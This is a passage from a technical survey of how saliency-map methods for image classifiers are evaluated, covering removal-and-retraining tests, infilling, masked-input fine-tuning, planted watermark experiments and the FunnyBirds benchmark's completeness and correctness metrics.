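which is generally not zero for the 12 uninformative inputs. The original model uses them to estimate the shared noise $\eta$ and subtract it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor: it says nothing about the class itself but helps to clean up an input that does. The fall in accuracy without retraining was therefore at least partly real, because the model did rely on those inputs. The retrained model could cancel the noise using the four informative inputs alone. ROAR correctly found where the data hold information about the class, which is not the same as finding what the original model used.

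### What the shape of the gap gives away

Retraining also lets the network learn from where pixels were removed. Suppose it must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so removing the highest-ranked pixels leaves a hole on that side, and the retrained network can use the hole to answer correctly. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already mentioned that the positions of missing pixels could serve as a cue.

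Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured the size of this leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the masks alone, which record where pixels were removed but contain no colours. For one method, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, its accuracy reached almost 80 per cent, against 85 for a network that saw the full images. They describe the leak with an identity from information theory:

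$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

Here $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask, $x'$ is the altered image, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is meant to measure only the first term on the right, which is what the remaining pixels reveal about the class once the mask is known. The second term is what the mask reveals about the class. The third term would offset the second, but it is zero if the altered image fully reveals the mask, as when every removed pixel has the same colour.

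Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), is therefore meant to hide the mask. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four adjacent pixels by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12. If the adjacent pixels are 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.5. When neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

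Rong and colleagues compared eight methods: Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and three noise-averaged versions of each. When they replaced removed pixels with a single colour and retrained the model, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first gave unrelated rankings of the methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. Infilling raised this correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining almost unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining became similar. Their correlation rose from 0.15 with the single colour to 0.84 with infilling when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Skipping retraining cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

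Infilling also changed how the methods ranked. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four versions with the fill colour and first with infilling. With infilling, the squared and variance versions, the type that had done so well in ROAR, ranked below plain Integrated Gradients. This test used small CIFAR-10 pictures, so it does not overturn the ImageNet table, but it makes that table hard to treat as a final judgement of the methods.

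Tests that agree more closely may still be wrong. Replacing an isolated pixel with the average of its neighbours can restore much of what the pixel showed, and filling a large gap this way produces a smooth patch that few photographs contain. Infilling therefore seems to involve the same trade-off that Picard and colleagues found with other replacements.

ROAR and ROAD may also both give better scores to smooth maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the maps of nine methods and controls before testing them on three datasets. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A filter that spreads each local maximum to its neighbours had a similar effect.

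These counts aren't conclusive, because blurring can improve a ranking without adding information. If importance comes in patches and a map is noisy, averaging neighbouring scores brings the ranking closer to the truth. A comparison of two random maps is more convincing. Song and colleagues removed 90 per cent of each picture in a set of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 61.95 per cent when they removed scattered pixels and 5.33 per cent when they removed a single rectangle at a random position, though neither choice depended on the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore have done well in ROAR partly because they remove compact regions, and a random order of scattered pixels was too weak a baseline for them.

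Song and colleagues also prove that a map with no information about the model can get the better ROAR score. In their example, the label equals the first of two independent coin flips. One model uses the first flip and another uses the second, and an accurate map marks whichever flip the model uses. When the map marks the second flip, removing it has no effect on the retrained model, which can still read the label from the first. A map that always marks the first flip scores better on average, even though it is the same for both models. The example is extreme, because a model that used only the second flip would be useless as a classifier. But like the suppressors, it shows that maps score well on ROAR for finding information about the label, whether or not the model uses that information.

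### Training the model on images with missing parts

Another option is to train the network on inputs with missing parts before explaining it, so that the maps and the test concern the same network. Hase and colleagues did this with text classifiers. They added copies of the texts to every training batch, with 50 to 95 per cent of the words removed. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. Many explanations then scored worse. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the standard models reacted erratically to texts with missing words, which made it easy to find words whose removal sent the confidence to 0 or 1. A standard model may therefore look easier to explain than it is.

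Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, brought this approach to natural photographs, as the synthetic FunnyBirds benchmark had done with parts of birds. They divided ImageNet pictures into 16 patches and trained existing networks further, with one random patch set to zero in half of the images. Because the choice of patch has nothing to do with the image or the map, the gap reveals nothing about the class. They then removed each patch in turn from every test image and computed

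$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big(A_{n,m}\big)_m,\; \big(f(x_n) - f(x_n^{(m)})\big)_m\Big)$$

where $A_{n,m}$ is the map's total score for patch $m$ of image $n$, $f$ is the logit of the correct class, $x_n^{(m)}$ is the image without the patch, and $r$ is the rank correlation.

After the extra training, ResNet-50's accuracy rose slightly on intact images, from 76.12 to 76.92 per cent, and rose from 41.94 to 53.97 per cent on images missing the patch whose removal was most damaging. Replacing removed pixels with random values or blur instead of zeros, in both training and testing, barely changed the ranking of methods. The new rankings correlated with the original at 0.99 for random values and 0.96 for blur.

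The ordinary methods scored low on ResNet-50. The best, a form of Integrated Gradients, reached only 0.25. BagNet-33, a network built to be explainable, reached 0.797 with its own maps. The test suits this network well because it adds up evidence from small pieces of the image, so removing a patch takes away roughly the evidence that the map assigns to it. BagNet-33 is less accurate, though, at 68.37 per cent.

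If a network can classify an image as "dog" from either the head or the tail, removing one patch at a time would make both seem unimportant, because the other would still be visible. The patches are also coarse, but with 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to tell apart.

A user who wants to explain an existing network still has to assume that the extra training did not change how the network reaches its answers. Hesse and colleagues found that the probability of the correct class differed by an average of 0.049 between the old and new ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Similar outputs make it likely that the old and new networks reach their answers in similar ways, but do not prove it. Their Grad-CAM maps were also similar, though using a saliency map to validate a test of saliency maps is somewhat circular.

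The same test without the extra training ranked the methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. The strangeness of the image therefore seems to distort the ranking only moderately when just a sixteenth of the picture is missing. The risk of distortion is greater in tests that remove most of the picture. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also fine-tunes the network before testing, and reports that it assesses explanations better than earlier tests did on several kinds of data.

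### Leaving patches out of a transformer

A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels, so something must fill every gap. A vision transformer treats its patches as a set, whose size can vary. Jain and colleagues removed patches by simply not passing them on, after the network had attached a position to each patch. The same thing can be done with an attention mask. In each layer, patch $i$ takes in information from patch $j$ with the weight

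$$a_{ij} = \frac{m_j\, e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k m_k\, e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is a score computed by the network and $m_j$ is 0 for a removed patch and 1 for any other. If three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first leaves the others with 0.6 and 0.4. No replacement colour enters the calculation.

Jain and colleagues found that removing large parts of the image this way often left the prediction of a small transformer, ViT-S, unchanged, and otherwise tended to change it to a related class. The transformer's LIME maps also passed the test that ResNet-50's had failed. Removing the regions they ranked highest changed predictions faster than removing random regions or regions taken from another network's maps. To check whether missing patches were strange to the transformer, Jain and colleagues trained a second one with half the patches missing. Removing patches affected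 the two transformers in much the same way, whereas similar training changed ResNet-50's behaviour a great deal and made its LIME maps pass the test. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also gives examples of partly hidden images that transformers classify correctly when the hidden patches are left out, but that ResNet-50 misclassifies.

This is good evidence that masking disturbs a transformer less than painting does, but masking works only for whole patches and only in transformers. Even with transformers, researchers don't always use it. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tests maps for vision transformers by setting patches to zero. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, the mean colour and blur, which makes them less dependent on any one colour, but all three can still produce strange images.

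### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared painting and masking on the same medical model, a transformer that classified MRI scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant. It tested seven methods of making maps on 116 scans. The table gives deletion scores for the five methods that depend on the class, and lower scores are better. The two versions of GMAR, which weights the transformer's attention by gradients, had identical deletion scores.

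| Map | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When the removed pixels were blacked out, the maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358, almost the same as the random order's 0.355. With attention masking, they scored between 0.336 and 0.417, against 0.512 for random. A second table in the paper lists scores of 0.445 and 0.447 for GMAR on what appears to be the same masking test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. At those scores, GMAR is barely distinguishable from random, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals either meet or almost do.

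"Black" here meant 10 standard deviations below the average, far darker than anything in the scans. The model's output seems to have collapsed almost at once. The scores are averages over three classes, and a model that gave every scan the same three probabilities would score exactly one third. With black, every order of removal scored close to one third, which left little room for a good map to stand out.

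Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the maps perform about as well as random masking when removed pixels are replaced with a fixed value. Their table supports this only for black. White was equally far outside the normal range, yet most of the maps did clearly better than random with it, so distance from the training data can't be the whole explanation. They also stress that the ranking of methods depends on the type of removal, but in this table gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM lead in all four columns, with scores too close to rank one above the other, and HiResCAM comes last in all four. The type of removal mainly changed how clearly the maps differed from random.

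The remaining two methods, attention rollout and last-layer attention, ignore the class. To make the comparison fair, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific map over the three classes. Under attention masking, the two attention methods scored 0.413 and 0.407. Averaging worsened Grad-CAM's score from 0.336 to 0.475, which was not clearly better than random, so its lead depended on class information. Results were also less favourable on the insertion test than on deletion. Grad-CAM still did well, at 0.637 against 0.505 for random, where higher is better, but Grad-SAM and GMAR scored only 0.525 to 0.531, within the margin of error.

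The model classified 57 per cent of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues point out that a map should be faithful to a poor model as well as a good one, so the low accuracy does not invalidate the comparison. But the results may not apply to a more accurate model, which may be more confident and react differently when parts of a scan are missing.

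## Do maps find a feature that the model is known to use?

A removal test can only estimate which pixels a network used. Experimenters can know part of the answer beforehand if they alter the training images or the network's connections. If a watermark is the only clue to the class, a network that classifies well must be using it, so a faithful map should mark it. If a region of the image has no connection to the output, any importance a map assigns to it is an error.

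Watermarks became the standard example because of a real case. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain a classifier that separated horses from cars. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than in the other, so the classifier could use it as a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes how this became a "powerful narrative" about maps revealing what a model has learned. But the case had no control, so it doesn't show whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had ignored it.

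### Making sure that the network uses the planted feature

A network may ignore a watermark added to one class if the objects in the pictures are enough to tell the classes apart. To prevent this, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, took photographs of easily confused bird species, two species at a time, and assigned the two labels at random. They then added an artefact to every image with one of the labels and left the other images alone. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a network could reach high accuracy only by using the artefact. On 200 test images, a network that ignored it would have less than one chance in $10^{43}$ of getting 95 per cent right.

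The artefact was a blurred margin, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels or a small text watermark. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, and 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these they measured how much of a map's total score fell inside the region $F$ that the artefact could occupy:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The same region counts in images without the watermark, because a missing watermark is evidence for the other label.

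Zhou and colleagues expected close to 100 per cent of a map's total score to fall inside the region, however small the region was. None of the five methods consistently came close. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of the score in regions that covered an average of 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have placed 40 per cent there. Based on these averages, a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times the score of one outside.

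This measure is strict because faint speckle adds up over a large area. If a watermark covers 4 per cent of a picture and every other pixel scores a tenth as much as a watermark pixel, a viewer would see the watermark in the map at once, but its share of the total score would be only 29 per cent. Comparing maps over the course of training is less sensitive to speckle. As a network's accuracy rose, it must have relied more on the artefact, so the artefact's share should have risen too. It rose consistently only for SHAP with the watermark.

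The maps also often detected a watermark better than the lack of one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happens with LIME because it works by hiding parts of the image, so it can hide a watermark that is there but can't add one that is missing. A user may therefore get a reasonable map for images with the watermark and a misleading one for images without it, even though the network uses the same clue in both.

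In another experiment, the birds kept some value as evidence. Each label survived with probability $r$, which ranged from 0.5 to 1, so the birds alone allowed an accuracy of at most $r$. The Shapley rule can divide the credit for a perfect network's accuracy between the birds and the artefact. The artefact raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1 if we add it first, and from at most $r$ to 1 if we add it after the birds. Its share of the total gain is therefore at least

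$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - r)\big]}{1 - 0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

With $r = 0.7$, the artefact's share should be at least 80 per cent. The share SHAP gave to watermarks clearly fell as $r$ rose, but the shares it gave to the other artefacts did not follow this pattern. This doesn't prove that SHAP is wrong, because the formula divides accuracy over many images, whereas SHAP divides the output for a single image.

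### Comparing two networks on the same picture

Knowing which of two maps should be brighter in a region is often easier than knowing how bright either should be. Yang and Kim (2019) built the BAM benchmark on this idea in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, to make 100,000 pictures in which every object appears equally often in every scene. They trained one network to classify the objects and another to classify the scenes. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy to chance and left the scene network's intact. Painting the scenes grey had the opposite effect.

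A method's model contrast score is the average score it gives the object's pixels in the object network minus the average it gives them in the scene network. Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the methods that score pixels. Yang and Kim then trained ten scene networks, the first with dogs pasted into one scene class, the second with dogs in two, and so on up to all ten. A dog identifies the class if it appears only in bamboo forests, but becomes less informative as dogs are added to other classes, and is no help once they appear in all ten. As dogs became more common, removing them from bamboo forests generally reduced accuracy by less. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in the accuracy loss. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed and kept tracing the dog's edges.

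Zhou and colleagues object that a scene network can reach high accuracy from the scenery alone, even when the dog identifies the class. The loss of accuracy suggests that these networks did use the dog, but the training images included no bamboo forests without dogs, so the unfamiliar combination may have caused some of the loss.

Yang and Kim also altered the pixels of a pasted dog until the network's outputs were nearly the same with the dog as without it. In one example, adding the dog changed the output vector by 0.2, compared with the vector's length of 31.9. A map should then give the dog's region about the same score as the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best, while most of the other methods gave the dog a much higher score in over 80 per cent of images.

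This result is less damaging than it looks, because a patch can leave the output unchanged when its effects cancel. If half of the dog adds 5 to a logit and the other half subtracts 5, the network uses both halves but the logit stays the same. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, so an accurate map would show the half that adds 5 as bright.

### Rules that combine several objects

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) tested saliency maps on more complicated reasoning. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses small black pictures that can contain a letter (A or B), a big white box and a small white box, and a rule determines each picture's label. In a simple rule, the label is 1 if the big box is present and 0 otherwise. In a complex one, the label depends on the small box if the big box is present, and on the letter if it is not. Kim and colleagues trained a network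 on each of seven rules until it was nearly perfect, and checked it on new pictures with every combination of objects that the rule covered.

A map counted as successful if more than half of its total score fell on the relevant objects. With simple rules, most methods passed on average, but gradient maps, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Scores shifted towards irrelevant objects whenever these were visible. Every method did worse with complex rules. Only one method, a version of relevance propagation, succeeded on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects, and only for one of the five complex rules. Integrated Gradients maps highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from them. Replacing the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums lowered the scores further.

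The answer key is debatable for some of these pictures. Under the complex rule above, for example, a picture with both boxes and the letter B has the label 1, and Kim and colleagues count both boxes as relevant and the letter as irrelevant. But if we remove the big box, the letter determines the label, which is still 1. Only removing the small box changes the label. A method based on Shapley values also includes cases without the big box, where the letter matters, so it can legitimately give the letter some credit, which SMERF counts as an error.

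Under three of the seven rules, an empty black picture has no label, so the network never trained on one. Any method that measures contributions relative to a black image therefore starts from an output that the rule doesn't determine. This means the low scores on complex rules are partly due to the choice of question, although that doesn't help a user who cannot tell the rules apart.

CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek, tests saliency maps on networks that answer questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. It scores each map by how well it highlights the objects that the question concerns, but a correct answer does not prove that the network used only those objects.

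### Cutting the connection

Researchers can be more certain, at least about which parts of an image cannot affect the output, if they change the network instead of the images. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid. In an ordinary network, all four can affect every logit, so a map for the dog at the top left may be correct even if it also marks another dog at the bottom right. In their DiFull test, each photograph passes through the network separately and has its own set of logits. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, but neither can affect the other's logits.

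This test scores a map by the share of its positive values that falls on the connected photograph, so a uniform map gets one quarter. Gradient-based methods scored nearly perfectly because the gradient for an unconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering such a pixel doesn't change the model's output.

Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class because it averages the gradient over the whole grid, which loses the information about where the gradient came from. For example, if a grid has two cells, with a gradient of 1 in the connected cell and 0 in the other, the average is one half. A learned pattern that is equally active in both cells then gives them the same score. This error could also occur in ordinary photographs with two similar objects, if only one of them affects the decision.

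RISE also gave scores to unconnected photographs. It gives a pixel with no influence a score equal to the average output over all masks, which is usually above zero. The test counts these as misplaced scores, though the map may still rank the connected pixels higher.

Passing DiFull proves little about a method's value to users. The gradient-based methods that did almost perfectly on it spread their positive scores nearly evenly over all four photographs when the network was left intact. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) also acknowledge that the test cannot judge which pixels matter within the connected photograph. A pass may also depend on how the network is written. Relevance propagation can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, so they note that someone could construct an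 equivalent network in which relevance reaches the unconnected photographs.

### The same watermark in three roles

Clark and colleagues ran the control that the horse case lacked. They trained three groups of small convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. For the first group, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was informative about the class. For the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. The third group trained on pictures without watermarks. Each group had 25 networks, one for each combination of five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

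They then tested every network on all three kinds of picture. The table shows the percentage chance that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Guessing would give 50.

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermarks | Tested with uninformative watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Uninformative | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
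| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained with informative watermarks lost 13 points when the watermark stopped indicating the class, which shows that they relied on it. The networks trained with uninformative watermarks did about equally well on all three kinds of picture.

To see whether the maps reflected this difference, Clark and colleagues measured the relative importance of the watermark:

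$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{average score of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average score of all pixels}}$$

A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels receive twice the average score. They made the maps for every test picture both with and without the watermark. These are the averages for cats with the watermark:

| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
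|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Relevance propagation, ε rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Relevance propagation, αβ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

An edge detector that uses no network scored 1.79. For the same cats without the watermark, the five methods gave that area scores between 0.99 and 1.24.

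Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variance in RIW, depending on the method. Among networks trained with watermarks, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. When networks trained without watermarks were included, how the network was trained explained 8 to 31 per cent.

So these methods would have highlighted the horse photographer's watermark whether or not the network used it as a shortcut to identify the class. A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect strong edges and high pixel values in the test picture rather than what the network learned.

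The networks trained without watermarks are weaker evidence that the maps respond to salience, even though their maps highlighted the watermark most. These networks were less accurate when watermarks appeared, and less accurate still when most of the watermarks were on dogs (bottom row of the accuracy table). On average, the watermark seems to have pushed them towards answering "cat". It therefore affected the output, and a faithful map should mark it. The comparison between informative and uninformative watermarks is better evidence against the maps.

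Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour code reversed, so that 0 meant the lightest shade and 1 the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks did about as well. But Gradient SHAP and the ε rule now gave the area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present.

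Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that many maps follow raw pixel values. A more specific explanation is the replacement value, which was zero by default for Gradient SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Reversing the colour code changed which colour zero stood for, as in the test by Kindermans and colleagues. When zero is white, a pale watermark is already close to the replacement value, so replacing it changes little.

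A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with lightness as the planted feature. The networks for which lightness was informative scored 96.8 on the same measure, and 64.3 once lightness no longer indicated the class. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network was trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in both brightened and darkened pictures, but only for the networks that had learned to use it, as a faithful method should.

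These results come from simple convolutional networks and five methods run with default settings. The experiments did not include Grad-CAM or LIME. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the animals may have scored as high as the watermark in some pictures.

### What absolute values hide

Clark and colleagues took the absolute values of the scores before averaging them across red, green and blue at each pixel. This can hide the difference they were testing for. Suppose a grey watermark brightens all three colours of a pixel equally, and the gradients there are 3, −2 and −1. They add up to zero, so a slight brightening has no effect on the logit. At another pixel the gradients are 2, 2 and 2, and the same brightening raises the logit. The average absolute value is 2 at both pixels, so they get the same score.

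The same can happen across pixels. A map that explains the "dog" logit should give the watermark mostly positive scores if the network treats it as evidence for "dog". If the network has instead learned to cancel the watermark out, positive and negative scores could balance. The signed total over the watermark might then distinguish the two networks even if the absolute total does not. The experiment does not rule this out, because all of its RIW figures use absolute values. Its results do apply to the many heat maps that show only the size of the scores.

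### Should a map mark a suppressor?

A watermark can also act as a suppressor, like the uninformative inputs that the linear model in the ROAR demonstration used to cancel noise. Let $z$ be the brightness of an animal's fur, which differs between cats and dogs, and let $\eta$ be the brightness that a watermark adds. One pixel shows fur under the watermark, and another shows the watermark on a black background:

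$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

If the watermark is equally common on cats and dogs, $x_2$ alone gives no information about the class, but the best model is still $f = x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $z$ exactly. The pixel $x_2$ is a suppressor, and the model's gradient for it is as large in magnitude as the gradient for $x_1$. The networks trained with uninformative watermarks may have used some of the watermark's pixels in this way.

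However, suppression can't explain the whole pattern in the RIW table. It would make the watermark brighter for those networks than for networks trained without watermarks, but Clark and colleagues found the opposite.

Researchers disagree about whether a map should mark a suppressor. Wilming and colleagues, cited by Clark and colleagues, count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class. Zhou and colleagues similarly expect uninformative features to lose their scores as a network improves, because they consider any reliance on such features harmful. In the example above, however, that reliance helps, since $f$ is accurate only because it uses $x_2$.

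Zhou and colleagues' benchmark may have the same problem. To detect whether someone darkened the centre of a photograph, a network could compare the centre with its surroundings. Zhou and colleagues would count any score on the surroundings as an error, because the surroundings alone carry no information about the label. But the network may be using them.

If faithfulness means agreement with what drives the model's output, a map of $f$ should highlight the suppressor, $x_2$. But a developer looking for shortcuts could easily mistake the suppressor for one. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a network that uses a watermark only to clean up the image could make it less accurate.

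No method that examines only the network and a single image can determine which kind of feature it has marked. The function $x_1 - x_2$ has the same gradient whether watermarks are equally common on cats and dogs or appear only on dogs. To find out, a developer has to count how often the watermark appears in each class of the data. Testing the network on pictures in which the watermark no longer indicates the class then shows whether its accuracy depends on that association. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, the two kinds of network differed by almost 10 points (79.0 against 88.6) on this test, which requires no saliency map.

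## What does the FunnyBirds benchmark test, and what did it find?

A planted watermark tests whether a saliency map finds one feature, but the map scores everything in the picture, and users read those scores as an order of importance. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests that order with computer-drawn birds. It removes a bird's parts one at a time, records how far the network's logit falls each time, and checks whether the map ranks the parts in the same order.

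### Birds with removable parts

Every bird has a plain body and five parts. Hesse and colleagues modelled 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. These allow 2,592 combinations, from which they drew 50 at random as species. Software renders each bird as a 3D scene with random viewpoint, lighting and background objects. There are 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4 per cent of the test birds correctly.

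To remove a part, FunnyBirds renders the scene again without it. The new image shows whatever was behind the part, so nobody has to choose replacement values for the removed pixels. Hesse and colleagues removed up to five random parts from the birds in half of the training images so that the networks would be familiar with incomplete birds. An incomplete bird may fit several species, and the training treats all of them as equally correct. For example, if two species fit, the network should give each a probability of one half.

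Unlike ordinary photographs, the training data therefore specify the right answer for each removal. But they specify only probabilities, not the logits that the benchmark measures, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The difference matters because most of these species can still be identified when any one part is missing. Of the other 2,591 possible combinations of parts, only 21 differ from a given species in exactly one part. If the 49 other species are drawn at random, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them is among those 21. The four remaining parts then still identify the bird, so a perfect network should stay almost certain of the species whichever part is missing. Its logit can still fall by a different amount for each part. The benchmark's ranking therefore shows how much each part adds to the logit, not which parts the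 network needs to get the answer right.

### How a map becomes part scores

The benchmark converts each map into two simpler forms, using what Hesse and colleagues call interface functions. The first function scores each part by adding up the map's values inside the part's outline, after widening the outline slightly to include the edges. The second lists the important parts, which are those with at least a share $t$ of the map's total.

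Adding up a map's values within each part favours large parts. A map with the same value everywhere gives each part a score proportional to its visible area, so it would probably rank the wings above the eyes in most pictures. If large parts also tend to matter more to the network, this uninformative map would do better than a random ranking. The published results don't include a constant map, so they don't show how much of a method's score comes from part size.

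### Does the map mark the right parts?

Three checks measure completeness, which is whether the marked parts account for the decision. Write $P(x_n)$ for the parts that the map marks in image $n$, $\hat f$ for the predicted species, and $[\cdot]$ for 1 if a statement is true and 0 if not. The controlled synthetic data check compares $P(x_n)$ with the sets of parts $\mathcal{P}'_{n,i}$ that are enough to identify the species:

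$$\mathrm{CSDC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_i \frac{|P(x_n) \cap \mathcal{P}'_{n,i}|}{|\mathcal{P}'_{n,i}|}$$

The preservation check keeps only the marked parts, which gives the image $x'_n$, and the deletion check removes them, which gives $x''_n$:

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\hat f(x'_n) = \hat f(x_n)\big], \qquad \mathrm{DC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\hat f(x''_n) \neq \hat f(x_n)\big]$$

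A map could pass all three by marking everything, so a fourth measure, distractibility, penalises it for marking what the network ignores:

$$\mathrm{D} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|P(x_n) \cap \mathcal{P}''_n|}{|\mathcal{P}''_n|}$$

The set $\mathcal{P}''_n$ contains every bird part and background object whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5 per cent. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because two networks can give exactly the same probabilities with logits of different sizes. A fall of 0.8 is 8 per cent of a logit of 10 but 4 per cent of a logit of 20, so the same fall can put a part in the set for one network and not for the other.

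The completeness score is the average of D and the mean of CSDC, PC and DC. Suppose a species can be identified from its wings and tail, or from its wings, beak and feet, and a map marks the wings and beak. The map marks half of the first set and two thirds of the second, so CSDC is the larger fraction, 0.67. If the network predicts a different species when shown only the wings and beak, PC is 0. If its prediction also changes when those parts are removed, DC is 1. If everything the map marks affects the network's output, D is 1. Completeness for this image is then 0.78.

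A useless map scores about 0.5. One that marks everything scores almost perfectly on the first three checks and 0 for distractibility, while one that marks nothing gets the reverse.

CSDC takes its sufficient sets from the design of the species, not from the network. If wings, beak and feet are enough to identify a species, a map that highlights them gets a full score on this check, even if the network recognises the bird by its wings and tail. The other checks do query the network.

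The completeness score also depends on the threshold $t$, which the benchmark tunes for the best trade-off between finding important parts and avoiding unimportant ones. Myana and colleagues describe a search over values of $t$ from 1 to 50 per cent. Each method therefore gets its completeness score at a favourable threshold, which a user with an ordinary photograph has no way to find.

### Does the map put them in the right order?

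Correctness comes closest to the definition of faithfulness used so far. The single deletion test removes one part at a time and computes

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

where $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the map's part scores and the falls in the logit for image $n$.

Suppose a map ranks the parts beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, and the measured falls rank them wings, beak, tail, eyes, feet. The tail is in the right place and each of the other four parts is one place off, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4:

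$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 4}{5\,(5^2 - 1)} = 0.8$$

The score for this image is $0.5 + 0.8/2 = 0.9$. A random order has an average correlation of 0, so it scores 0.5 on average. Its mean score over 500 images would nearly always be between 0.48 and 0.52.

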